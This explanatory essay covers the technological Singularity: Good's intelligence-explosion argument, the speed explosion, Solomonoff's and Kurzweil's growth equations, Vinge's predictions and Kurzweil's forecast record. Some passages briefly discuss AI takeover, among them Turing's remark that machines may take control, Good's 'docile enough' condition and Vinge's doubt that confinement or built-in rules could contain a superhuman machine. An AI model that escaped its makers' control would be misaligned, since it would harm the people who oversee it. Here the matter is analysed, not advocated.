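# The Technological Singularity and the organisations founded on it: the Singularity Institute, the Lifeboat Foundation and their successors

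## What is the technological Singularity?

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical future point at which minds more intelligent than any human being, most likely machines, take over advancing technology. Writers who expect it believe that progress would then be far faster than it is now, and that people today can foresee little or nothing of the results. The usual explanation is what the British statistician Irving John Good called an "intelligence explosion": a machine better than people at designing machines would design a better one, which would do the same in turn. Some writers use "Singularity" to mean this mechanism, some the unpredictability that would follow it, and others the general acceleration of technical change, so much of the disagreement over whether the Singularity is coming is between people who mean different things by it.

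Three authors largely shaped the idea as it stands today. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, introduced the term in a 1983 opinion article and made the case at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, argued from historical trends in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) and reached general readers with a 2005 book. The philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument in premises and conclusions for an academic audience in *The Singularity* (2010). Two organisations have tried to prepare for what these authors describe. The Singularity Institute aimed to make the consequences of an intelligence explosion good rather than bad. It was founded in July 2000, according to a note by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky in *The Plan to Singularity*, and was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January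 2013. The Lifeboat Foundation addresses a wider range of dangers, including artificial intelligence.

### Von Neumann's remark and Good's argument

The word "singularity" was applied to technological progress before the theory was developed. After the mathematician John von Neumann died in 1957, his friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote a memorial article about him. In that article, *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be carrying humanity towards "some essential singularity", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, often because its value grows without limit. Ulam is paraphrasing here, though he quotes von Neumann directly in the sentence before, so it is not certain which of them chose the word. The sentence also does not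 mention thinking machines. Vinge wrote that von Neumann appeared to have normal progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intellect the essence of the Singularity.

Good brought machines into the idea of the Singularity, though he was not quite the first to write about them in this way. Alan Turing had written in 1951 that we should at some stage expect machines to take control, and Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces Good's own idea back to a piece of 1959. The version usually cited comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which most later authors date to 1965. It reads:

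1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make.

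The first two steps leave a gap in the argument. A machine that outdoes everybody at everything is by definition better than people at designing machines, but it does not follow by definition that it can design a machine better than itself. Chalmers argues that if people designed the machine, it is no better than the best machine people can design. Because it is a better designer than people, it can design something better than that, and therefore better than itself. Similar reasoning applies to each machine that follows.

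This is a reasonable repair, but it assumes that a better designer can always find a better design. Even if that is true, the improvements may shrink. Suppose the first machine's successor is 10 points better on some intelligence scale, the next is 5 points better, the next 2.5, and so on forever. Every machine improves on its maker, as the argument requires, but the total gain never exceeds 20 points. An explosion requires the improvements to stay large, and Good's four steps include no reason to expect that.

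Good said the machine would be the last necessary invention only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge includes those words, but Chalmers ends the quotation just before them, as does Awret in his *Introduction* (2012) to a journal issue on Chalmers's paper. The condition is strange, because the machine would tell us how to control it only if it were already cooperative, which is when we would need that help least. Good was no pessimist, though. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, though nobody did. Vinge complained that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. In Vinge's view, such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans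 are the tools of rabbits.

Later writers use their own terms for these concerns. Good's ultraintelligent machine is close to what they call a superintelligence. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom defines this as an intellect that far outdoes the ablest people in nearly every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. Chalmers calls it AI++ and suggests defining it as at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

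### Three meanings of one word

Discussions of the Singularity had become muddled, so Yudkowsky (2007) sorted them into three schools. He gave each a fairly modest core claim and a more ambitious strong claim.

Accelerating change is Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that technological progress speeds up because each advance helps produce the next, while people intuitively expect the coming decades to bring only as much change as past ones did. Its strong claim is that this acceleration follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

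The event horizon idea comes from Vinge, and Yudkowsky regards it as the original meaning of the term. The idea is that human brains have produced all technology so far, and once something smarter produces it, the future becomes different in kind. The strong version claims that the future becomes absolutely unpredictable, because you would have to be at least as smart as a superhuman mind to know what it would do. For example, you would have to play chess as well as the computer Deep Blue to know where it would move. This claim seems too strong, because a weak player who cannot guess Deep Blue's next move can still be fairly sure of losing. Similarly, someone who knew a superintelligence's goals might foresee the outcome without foreseeing the steps.

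The intelligence explosion is Good's argument, and Yudkowsky counts himself among its advocates. The core claim is that minds able to improve minds create a feedback loop. The strong claim is that this loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement setting off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and that it reaches superintelligence before it hits physical limits. If successive improvements were 10, 5 and 2.5 points, the reaction would die out.

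Any of these claims can be true while another is false. If computers kept getting cheaper at a steady exponential rate until 2100, but human engineers still did all the designing, there would be accelerating change without an intelligence explosion. If hardware progress flattened next year, and a decade later a small team wrote a program that could rewrite itself, better each time, there would be an intelligence explosion that nobody could have predicted from a smooth curve. If biologists found a way to make a few people far more intelligent than anyone now alive, but those people could not find a second such improvement, Vinge's horizon would arrive without an intelligence explosion.

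The core claims are compatible, but the strong claims, as Yudkowsky points out, tend to contradict each other. For example, a forecaster might describe the computers of 2099 by extending Moore's law (the regular doubling of what computer chips can do) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. But if the strong horizon claim is true, nobody can predict that world, and if the strong explosion claim is true, progress would speed up sharply rather than keep the old pace he assumes.

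Vinge's 1993 essay combines all three schools within a few pages. It starts from a steady hardware trend, describes intelligent entities creating more intelligent ones on an ever shorter time scale, and concludes that our models must be discarded. Chalmers distinguishes three different senses of the word. The loose sense covers any ever more rapid technological change with unpredictable consequences, while the very strict sense means a point where speed and intelligence go to infinity. He adopts an intermediate sense, Good's intelligence explosion, which he calls the core sense.

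### The speed explosion

The strict sense needs an argument for infinity, and one such argument requires no gain in intelligence. It came up in November 1996 on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. Robin Hanson, later an economist at George Mason University, had raised the worry that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each improvement. Yudkowsky replied that this did not matter. Computer power doubles every two years. Once computers do the research, it doubles every two *subjective* years, meaning two years as the researchers experience them, and researchers running on faster computers get through a subjective year in less time.

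The sum is easy to check. Two years after machines reach human level, their speed doubles. The next doubling takes the same amount of thought at twice the speed, so it takes one year; the one after that takes six months, then three months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 4 years

Each term covers half of the remaining distance to 4, so the total approaches 4 but never passes it, and infinitely many doublings fit within the four years. After ten doublings, the machines think about a thousand times as fast as at the start, and a day and a half is left. After twenty, they think about a million times as fast, and two minutes are left.

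Hanson (1996) replied that computer power is not the same as intelligence, and that the doubling itself needed a more detailed argument. Both objections are reasonable. Vinge had already asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after living the equivalent of a thousand years. The series of doubling times converges only if every part of the cycle speeds up along with the designers. Suppose that each new generation of computers also takes a fixed three months to manufacture. The cycles then last 27 months, 15 months, 9 months and 6 months, and approach one doubling every three months. Growth would still be very fast, but it would never become infinite. Real delays of this kind are substantial. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* identifies training new models as the shortest lag in AI development and building new chip factories as the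 longest. Yudkowsky later marked as obsolete the 1996 article in which he set out the argument and predicted a Singularity by 2021.

The argument was not new in 1996. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had put it into equations eleven years earlier. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, lets *c* stand for the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, and *x* for the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. *R* is the rate of spending on artificial researchers, and *A* is a constant that he chooses so that a community of the original size doubles *x* every four years. Then:

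dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

Money buys artificial researchers, and buys more of them as computing gets cheaper; the more researchers there are, the faster computing gets cheaper. Combining the equations gives

dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

Because growth depends on the square of *c*, the community reaches infinite size at a finite date for any positive rate of spending. When *R* is 1, enough to match the whole human community in a year at constant prices, this takes between four and five years. When *R* is 0.1, it takes about 11 years. Cutting *R* a hundredfold, from 1 to 0.01, lengthens the time less than fivefold, to between 21 and 22 years.

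Solomonoff's example was the middle one. Ten thousand machines with the power of a human brain would have cost about $100 billion in 1985, and he expected the price to fall to $100 million in forty years. Spending $10 million a year from then on would lead to the "infinity point" about 11 years later, or around 2036. This date depends on someone having already discovered a general theory of machine problem solving, which he thought might take 1 to 50 years.

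Chalmers says the intelligence explosion and the speed explosion are logically independent, though they work well together. If each generation of machines were twice as fast as the last and 10 per cent more intelligent, and nothing got in the way, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within four years.

### Why nobody should expect a literal infinity

People often confuse growth that becomes infinite at a finite date with exponential growth, which never reaches infinity. A quantity that doubles every two years grows about a thousandfold in twenty years and about a million billionfold in a century, but it is still finite. Its doubling time stays the same, whereas in growth that becomes infinite at a finite date, the doubling time shrinks as the quantity grows. The simplest case is the hyperbola N = C/(T − t), where each doubling takes half as long as the one before, exactly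 as in Yudkowsky's series, and N has no finite value when t reaches T. Even the "exponential growth in the rate of exponential growth" that Kurzweil claims would remain finite at every date.

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, in *Doomsday* (1960), fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population and found that the number of people would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They chose the day as a joke (it is von Foerster's 115th birthday), but the curve fitted the data reasonably well. Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, revisited the question with data up to 2023 and found that population entered a hyperbolic regime around 1700, with an extrapolated singularity in 2030. A quantity can grow hyperbolically for more than two centuries and still slow down well before the singularity, as world population did. Its growth rate has been falling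 since the 1960s, and in October 2026 the world has a little over eight billion people.

Physics limits how fast computers can become. No signal travels faster than light, so passing a result from one part of a machine to another takes a minimum time that depends on the machine's size, and a machine with finite energy can carry out only so many operations per second. Chalmers accepts that the series would be stopped either by relativity and quantum mechanics or just by a finite supply of energy. Solomonoff took the infinity in his own equations as a sign that they break down near that point, as infinities in science usually are. He had least trust in his assumption that the cost of computing would keep falling steadily, which had so far depended on a succession of new inventions, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He called infinity "a bit high" and settled for a scientific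 community a hundred times the size of the existing one.

That is still an enormous change. Chalmers thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits on processing, and he is surely right about speed at least, since a neuron fires at most some hundreds of times a second while an ordinary processor runs through billions of cycles. The limits rule out a singularity in the strict sense but leave Good's intelligence explosion possible, and its ceiling could be just above the most capable human or very far beyond.

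## What did Vernor Vinge predict, and on what grounds?

Vinge came to the idea of the Singularity through a problem in writing science fiction. He taught at San Diego State University from 1972, first mathematics and then computer science, and wrote fiction mostly in the summers. Like other writers of his kind, he tried to work out in detail what technology would make possible, and he found that careful extrapolation now led quickly to things nobody could picture. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. It first appeared in print in January 1983, in a column of about 900 words for the magazine *Omni*.

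In the column, Vinge predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the world would then "pass far beyond our understanding". He compared the transition to the centre of a black hole. He said an author setting a story more than a century ahead would need a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible. He also allowed for routes other than computers. Sandomir (2024), in *Vernor Vinge, innovative science fiction novelist, dies at 79*, quotes a passage saying that it would make little difference to the result whether the work was "cast in silicon or DNA".

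Vinge made the full case ten years later, in March 1993, at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. He predicted that within thirty years humans would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended".

### Four routes and one trend

Vinge listed four ways in which this might happen:

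- Computers become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, wakes up as a superhuman entity.
- The connection between people and computers becomes so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect.

Vinge took the number of routes as a reason for confidence. But he wrote that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, and he added in a note to a later reprint that the fourth does too, indirectly. If hardware stalled, all four could fail together, which makes it less likely that at least one succeeds than if they were independent. Four independent routes, each with a 30 per cent chance of success, would give a 76 per cent chance of at least one success.

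Vinge expected very fast change because of a comparison with evolution. Animals adapt only as fast as natural selection allows, because each variation has to succeed or fail in the real world. People can try things out in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running such simulations at far higher speeds would outpace us as we outpaced the animals. In a 1995 interview that Elon University quotes, he called his claim "very narrow" and said that if we ever make machines as smart as humans, it is only a small leap to machines smarter than any human. The comparison with animals gives some reason to expect large effects once such machines exist, but no reason to expect them by a particular date.

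Vinge based his date on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had spent the previous thirty years promising results within thirty years. To keep his own deadline from moving in the same way, Vinge gave specific years, saying he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

The trend gives a date only if you know how much computing a brain does, and in 1993 nobody did. Vinge reports that at a workshop in August 1992, most participants expected computers to match the brain's computing power in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while another thought they might be short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, the first gap would take about 20 years to close and the second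 about 66, until the late 2050s.

Estimates of the brain's computing power still differed in 2008, when the science journalist John Horgan reviewed them for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. One estimate was ten quadrillion operations a second, based on a quadrillion connections between neurons, each handling ten signals a second. The neurobiologist Steven Rose told Horgan that the true figure might be many orders of magnitude higher, because brains may also compute through genes and hormones. A Japanese supercomputer passed ten quadrillion operations a second in 2011 but showed no sign of awareness.

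Vinge expected the software to be "a tricky process" with many false starts, so that intelligent machines would arrive only after hardware had become much more powerful than the brain. But the hardware trend cannot be used to work out how long the software will take, so his date rested on both a measured trend and a guess. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) told an audience of computing specialists not to accept a trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", and to prepare for several scenarios instead.

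The thirty years ran out in March 2023 without a superhuman intelligence. Vinge predicted only the "means" to create one in the paper's opening summary, but in the body he said that it would be created within thirty years. The 2005 to 2030 window is a separate, more cautious claim, and it is still open in October 2026. When friends asked whether the Singularity was on schedule, Vinge (2010) answered that he was standing by those dates. He died of Parkinson's disease on 20 March 2024, aged 79.

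### Fast minds and different minds

Vinge thought most speculation about superintelligence wrongly pictured a mind like ours running faster, which he called "weak superhumanity". At a million times human speed, such a mind would live through about 19,000 years in one of our weeks. He guessed that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time.

"Strong superhumanity" would be a different kind of mind. Vinge illustrated this with his question about the speeded-up dog: speed alone might never give it a human insight, but the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired its mind first. He admitted that such a mind was hard to describe, but he expected it to communicate far faster than speech, copy and merge parts of itself, and grow or shrink to suit the problem.

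His claim that we cannot understand the world after the Singularity depends on this second kind. A fast human mind would be formidable, but its aims and methods would be familiar, and historians could probably make sense of what it did. However, the hardware trend supports only the first kind. Faster chips make a given program run faster, but they give no reason to expect that anybody will discover how to redesign a mind to be more capable.

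The distinction is not entirely firm, though. A human-like mind with 19,000 years to work could study minds and design a better one, which a dog could not do. Copying does not require a new kind of mind either, since anyone can copy a program. If a fast human-like mind can build a better one, speed might be enough to start with. This assumes, as Good's argument does, that a better design exists and can be found.

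### Could anyone hold back?

Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He argued that every advance in automation gives its owner such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a country which forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. Progress would therefore continue even if all the world's governments understood the threat and were "in deadly fear of it".

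This is convincing for inventions that benefit whoever makes them. Deadly fear changes the calculation, however, if the danger falls on the builder too. Suppose that winning the race is worth *W*, and that there is a probability *p* that the machine ruins everybody, the winner included, at a cost of *L* to each. A state that builds while its rivals hold back can expect

(1 − p)W − pL

If everyone holds back, nobody gains or loses anything, so building is better than shared restraint only when *p* is less than W/(W + L). If ruin is nine times as bad as victory is good, shared restraint is better once the risk exceeds 10 per cent.

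Fear alone does not bring that outcome about, because a state that holds back while a rival builds runs nearly the same risk of ruin and also loses the race. Each state has to believe that the others will hold back, which requires some way to detect cheating. Detection is easier if the work needs rare chips and enormous amounts of electricity than if it can be done on a desktop computer. The other states must also have time to respond before a cheat finishes. Firms would need a government to make their competitors stop too, because a firm that stops alone loses its customers.

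States have sometimes met these conditions. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, where each could detect the others' explosions, and left underground tests out of the treaty because they were harder to detect. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no system of inspections, but ran a large secret programme in breach of it, as Vinge would have expected. His "will" is too strong, but his pessimism is reasonable wherever rivals cannot check on each other.

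Vinge thought people could still influence how the Singularity began, even through small actions, though he admitted that it might not be clear which actions were right. He also doubted that physical confinement or built-in rules would be enough to keep a superhuman machine safe.

### Joining people and computers

Vinge favoured intelligence amplification, his name for making people more capable by joining them to computers and networks. He thought it was probably a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than pure AI. He reasoned that evolution had already solved the hardest problems in the human brain, so building on it should be easier than working out what we are and then making a machine that matches all of it. He wrote that someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any existing written intelligence test.

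Vinge suggested practical projects, such as computer access that did not tie the user to a desk, direct links to the brain for stroke patients, and chess tournaments for teams of people and computers. Smartphones have since provided the first of these. Organisers held tournaments for mixed chess teams from 1998 on, and for some years a person with a computer could beat either alone. Then the programs improved so much that the human partner had little left to add. If other kinds of work go the same way, amplifying human intelligence may be a step towards AI rather than an alternative to it. By 2010 Vinge himself had noticed that there are only a few billion people to connect, however good the network, while the machine side has far more room to grow.

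Vinge had hoped to show that amplifying human intelligence was safer, but in 1993 he reported that he could not. One reader of his draft objected that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Humans also evolved amid competition that was often deadly, so a mind built from nothing might be more benign than an enhanced person. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, credited his friend Mike Gannis with a version of this objection. Gannis joked that if people were going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only himself to go first. Vinge accepted the objection.

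The objection is reasonable about people but rather too optimistic about machines. A machine without our inherited aggression does not necessarily have goodwill, and it could do great harm while pursuing a goal that its makers had chosen badly. Vinge's answer was to keep the research public and spread its benefits widely, so that many people could keep up with events and advise on them. In 2010 he still thought that a sudden, extreme amplification would not be especially safe, though a gradual one might be.

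### The signs he named in advance

Vinge listed symptoms people should see as the Singularity approached, and one they should see if it was not coming. Few forecasters do this, and it makes his view much easier to test.

Vinge expected automation to replace "higher and higher level jobs", and it has. As of late 2026, AI systems write working software, draft contracts and help prove new theorems, all of which required highly trained people in 1993. He also expected true technological unemployment, but mass unemployment has not followed. The first prediction is impressive, but it is weak evidence for a Singularity, because automation would take over increasingly skilled work for a long time even if it were going to stop just short of the most skilled jobs.

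The second symptom was that radical ideas would spread ever faster. Vinge said that when he started writing, his ideas took decades to reach the wider culture, but that by 1993 the delay seemed more like eighteen months. He added that he might just be losing his imagination as he got older. There is no agreed way to measure this, and the history of his own idea is evidence against his claim. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction records a 1989 use of "Singularity" in a science-fiction magazine that mistakes him for two people, "Vernor and Vinge". The *New Yorker* explained the word to its readers in 2011, 28 years after the *Omni* column, and associated it with Kurzweil.

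He also thought the decisive event would probably surprise even the researchers involved, who would protest that they had only been "tweaking some parameters". No such event has occurred, so this prediction cannot yet be tested. There have been smaller surprises of this kind. Researchers who trained large language models to predict the next word found that the models could also do arithmetic, translate and write programs, although nobody had built in each ability separately. But the models improved in public over years, so other people had time to react.

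In his 2005 terms, this looks like a "soft takeoff", a transition that takes years, rather than a "hard takeoff", which might take less than 100 hours and have no obvious precursors. He considered a hard takeoff plausible, even likely, and found it very difficult to be optimistic about. In a 2008 essay that Gizmodo quotes, he based the possibility partly on computer worms such as Slammer, which in 2003 infected most of the vulnerable machines on the internet in about ten minutes. The comparison is weak because a worm only copies a finished program, whereas a hard takeoff would require new discoveries at that speed. His position also implies that an absence of symptoms cannot reassure anyone, since a hard takeoff might have no obvious ones beforehand.

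Vinge's most precise sign was one that would count against the Singularity. If brains were vastly more powerful than most people thought, or if machines could not think at all, hardware curves would begin to level off in the early 2000s because designers would be unable to automate their increasingly complex work. Processor clock speeds did stall around 2004, at a few billion cycles per second, after rising for decades. But the cause was heat, not complexity, and engineers went on to put more processors side by side. The fastest supercomputer passed a quadrillion operations a second in 2008 and a thousand times that in 2022. That is a doubling every 17 months, which is somewhat slower than before but far from levelling off.

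Vinge expected that in a world where no machine ever woke up, simple, repetitive hardware would go on improving longest and would mainly provide very good entertainment. Graphics processors, which repeat the same simple circuits thousands of times to draw video games, did keep improving, and they turned out to be what neural networks needed.

### If the Singularity does not happen

Vinge returned to the possibility of failure on 15 February 2007, in a talk for the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) supposed that nobody works out how to "do the software". Larger and larger projects fail, until no amount of money can disguise the failures. Customers stop paying for faster chips that they cannot use, and manufacturers slow down, so Moore's law ends before reaching a physical limit. He called this the "Age of Failed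 Dreams" and imagined elderly enthusiasts in 2040 asking where the Singularity had gone.

In his 2005 talks he had expressed this possibility as a joke law, "Murphy's counterpoint to Moore's Law": the greatest possible effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. If hardware doubles every two years, software then improves by the same fixed amount every two years, and a thousandfold gain in hardware brings just ten such steps. Large language models have improved in a loosely similar way, with each further step needing several times as much computing, yet they became useful because companies were willing to pay for many such steps. Another of his symptoms, that creating software would remain the province of software engineering, looks doubtful now that AI systems write so much of it.

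The rest of the talk was about how humanity might survive for thousands of years without a Singularity. He described a return to the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War, a golden age with a smaller and richer population, and a "Wheel of Time" in which civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. He found the wheel much more plausible than the golden age. He still considered the Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, though this would be consistent with thinking catastrophe much more likely than the Singularity.

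His remedy was self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, so he wanted a space programme that would first cut the cost of reaching orbit at least tenfold. The Lifeboat Foundation cites this talk in *Dr. Vinge* and counts him as an advocate of its mission. Vinge added that he did not mean the settlements as a way to avoid the Singularity. He also expected them to matter if it came, but in circumstances nobody could yet imagine.

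## How did Ray Kurzweil arrive at 2029 and 2045, and how good is his record?

Vinge had to guess how long the software would take, but Ray Kurzweil thinks progress in computing is regular enough to forecast. Kurzweil is an engineer who built early machines for reading printed text aloud and recognising speech. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) writes that he began collecting data on technology around 1980 to time his own projects, because most inventions fail due to bad timing.

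Kurzweil derived two forecasts from the data, and *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes both. He expects that by 2029 AI will match people at everything they can do, and that by 2045 people will have merged with the machines and raised their effective intelligence a billionfold. He calls the second event the Singularity.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is the claim that technology improves exponentially because each generation helps to build the next. For example, engineers use existing computers to design new ones, so better computers make the next design easier. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil added that people spend more on developing a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the rate of growth itself increases.

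Kurzweil accepts that any single method eventually reaches its limit. Its progress follows an S-curve, starting slowly, rising fast and then flattening. But as one method nears its limit, engineers have more reason to look for another, and the next S-curve begins. He counts five such methods in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected the fifth to be exhausted by 2019 and three-dimensional chips to take over. His main evidence is a chart of how many calculations per second $1,000 bought on 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. By his reading, this figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

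Kurzweil has narrowed what the law covers. In 2001 he applied it to any evolutionary process, including all technology. By 2010 he applied it only to information technologies, and complained about critics who brought up the number of blades on a razor. The narrower law is easier to defend, since airliners, for example, are no faster than they were in the 1960s. But he also said that other fields come under the law once they become information technologies, and that medicine had just done so. Unless we can tell in advance which fields have made this change, slow progress in a field can never be evidence against the law.

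Kurzweil's prediction of 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century assumes that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. He does not show his calculation, but counting each decade at the rate it reaches by its end gives roughly his figure. The first decade counts as 20 years of progress at the 2001 rate, the second as 40 and the tenth as 10,240, for a total of 20,460. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total is about 14,800. Neither total means very much, because nobody has a unit for progress in general.

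### The equations

Computing does have a unit, and Kurzweil gives a small mathematical model of it. The clearest version is in Kurzweil (2005), *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Let *V* be the computing speed that a unit of money buys, *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and *t* time. The model makes two assumptions:

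V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

The first equation makes computing power proportional to knowledge. The second makes the rate at which knowledge grows proportional to computing power. The constants c₁ and c₂ set the strength of each effect. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

dW/dt = c₁c₂W, and so W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t)

where W₀ is the knowledge at the start and e is about 2.718. This is ordinary exponential growth.

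To get faster growth, Kurzweil adds *N*, the resources that people devote to computation, which grow exponentially too. The constant c₃ is their starting level and c₄ their growth rate:

N = c₃e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

Knowledge now grows at a percentage rate that itself rises exponentially. The solution is

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)]

Here W₀ is a constant that sets the overall scale, and "exp" means e raised to the power in the brackets. This is a double exponential, because the exponent contains another exponential. The 2001 essay has the same assumptions but a faulty solution, in which the exponent grows only with the square of time.

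Both curves are finite at every date. Kurzweil considered equations that reach infinity, such as dW/dt = W², but rejected them because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy. The writer Kevin Kelly objected that an exponential curve looks the same everywhere and so has no special point. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) agreed that the growth is smooth and said that "singularity" referred to the event horizon of a black hole, past which it is difficult to see. The date of the Singularity, whether 2045 or any other year, therefore cannot be derived from the equations alone. Someone has to choose a level of computing that counts as transformative and read off when the curve reaches it.

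The model also depends heavily on its second assumption. If discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, so that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the square root of *W* instead of *W*, it will rise only with the square of time. The model leaves out human researchers too, who did nearly all the work of designing computers for most of the twentieth century.

There is a further problem when we compare the model with the data. Kurzweil fitted this formula to his machines, where *S* is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys and *Y* is the year:

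S = 10^[6 × 3.4^((Y − 1900)/100) − 11]

The formula has the same form as the double exponential above, so we can read off c₄, the growth rate of spending. This implies that spending rises 3.4-fold in a century, or about 1.2 per cent a year. Kurzweil put spending on computation at about $1 trillion a year in 2005. At 1.2 per cent annual growth, the world would have been spending nearly $300 billion a year in 1905, when computing meant adding machines and punched-card tabulators. So even if the formula describes the prices well, growing spending does not explain them in the way he suggests.

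The fit is also open to question. The economist William Nordhaus collected his own data for *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) and found a major break in the trend around the Second World War. This looks more like slow progress followed by fast progress than one smooth trend since 1890.

### From the curve to the dates

To get dates from the price of computing, Kurzweil needed an estimate of how much computing a brain does. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In 2005 he used 10¹⁶, based on what it would take to reproduce the functions of the brain's regions. He thought simulating every neuron in detail would take about 10¹⁹.

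His formula then gives the date when $1,000 will buy one brain's worth of computing. For 2023, the exponent on 3.4 is 1.23, and 3.4 to that power is 4.505. Multiplying by 6 and subtracting 11 gives 16.03, so $1,000 should have bought about 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2023, the date he gives. If a brain needs 10¹⁹ instead, the date moves only to 2031. This is why Kurzweil does not worry much about errors in his brain estimate, although the argument works only if prices keep to the curve.

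Computing hardware has fallen behind Kurzweil's curve. A leading graphics card that went on sale in October 2022 for $1,599 performed about 83 trillion standard operations a second. That is about 5 × 10¹³ for $1,000, some 200 times short of 10¹⁶. The card was about eight times as fast at the lower precision that neural networks tolerate, but still about 25 times short. Kurzweil's curve had reached these levels between four and seven years earlier. This is a fairly small error for a forecast made two decades ahead, but the curve requires ever faster improvement, so the gap will widen if prices keep falling only at their recent rate.

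Kurzweil has always said that hardware alone is not enough, so the 2029 date also depends on software. In Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, he predicted that machine computation would overtake human computation in the 2020s, but admitted that software was improving much more slowly. He hoped to develop the software by working out how the brain works. In 2006 he expected scientists to understand the principles of the brain's several hundred regions within about twenty years. Affordable hardware in 2023 and a usable account of the brain in about 2026 would leave a few years to combine them. This makes 2029 a reasonable estimate on his assumptions, although it is not calculated from a formula.

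For 2045, he compared machines with everybody at once. Ten billion brains at 10¹⁶ each make 10²⁶ calculations per second. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he supposed that $1,000 would buy this much by the mid-2040s, and that the world would spend about $1 trillion a year on computing. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so one year's new machines would have a billion times the computing power of all human brains. His own formula puts this in 2049, and makes the multiple for 2045 about 24 million. Other thresholds give quite different dates:

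| Computing bought with $1 trillion, compared with ten billion human brains | Year on Kurzweil's formula |
|---|---|
| Equal | 2026 |
| A thousand times as much | 2034 |
| A million times as much | 2042 |
| A billion times as much | 2049 |

In June 2024 Kurzweil told the *Guardian* that we would expand intelligence "a millionfold by 2045", so he had cut the multiple from a billion to a million and kept the year. Hanson's objection that computing power is not the same as intelligence applies here too, since nobody knows how much a billion times the computation would add to what a mind can do.

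### How his forecasts turned out

Kurzweil's supporters often cite his record. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains forecasts for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, and in 2010 he graded the 2009 forecasts himself. He judged 115 of the 147 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong, and claimed a success rate of 86 per cent. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports an earlier count, in which he listed 108 forecasts from the same book and judged 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct. The programmer Dan Luu, who has reviewed the records of several futurists, notes that others often repeat the 86 per cent figure.

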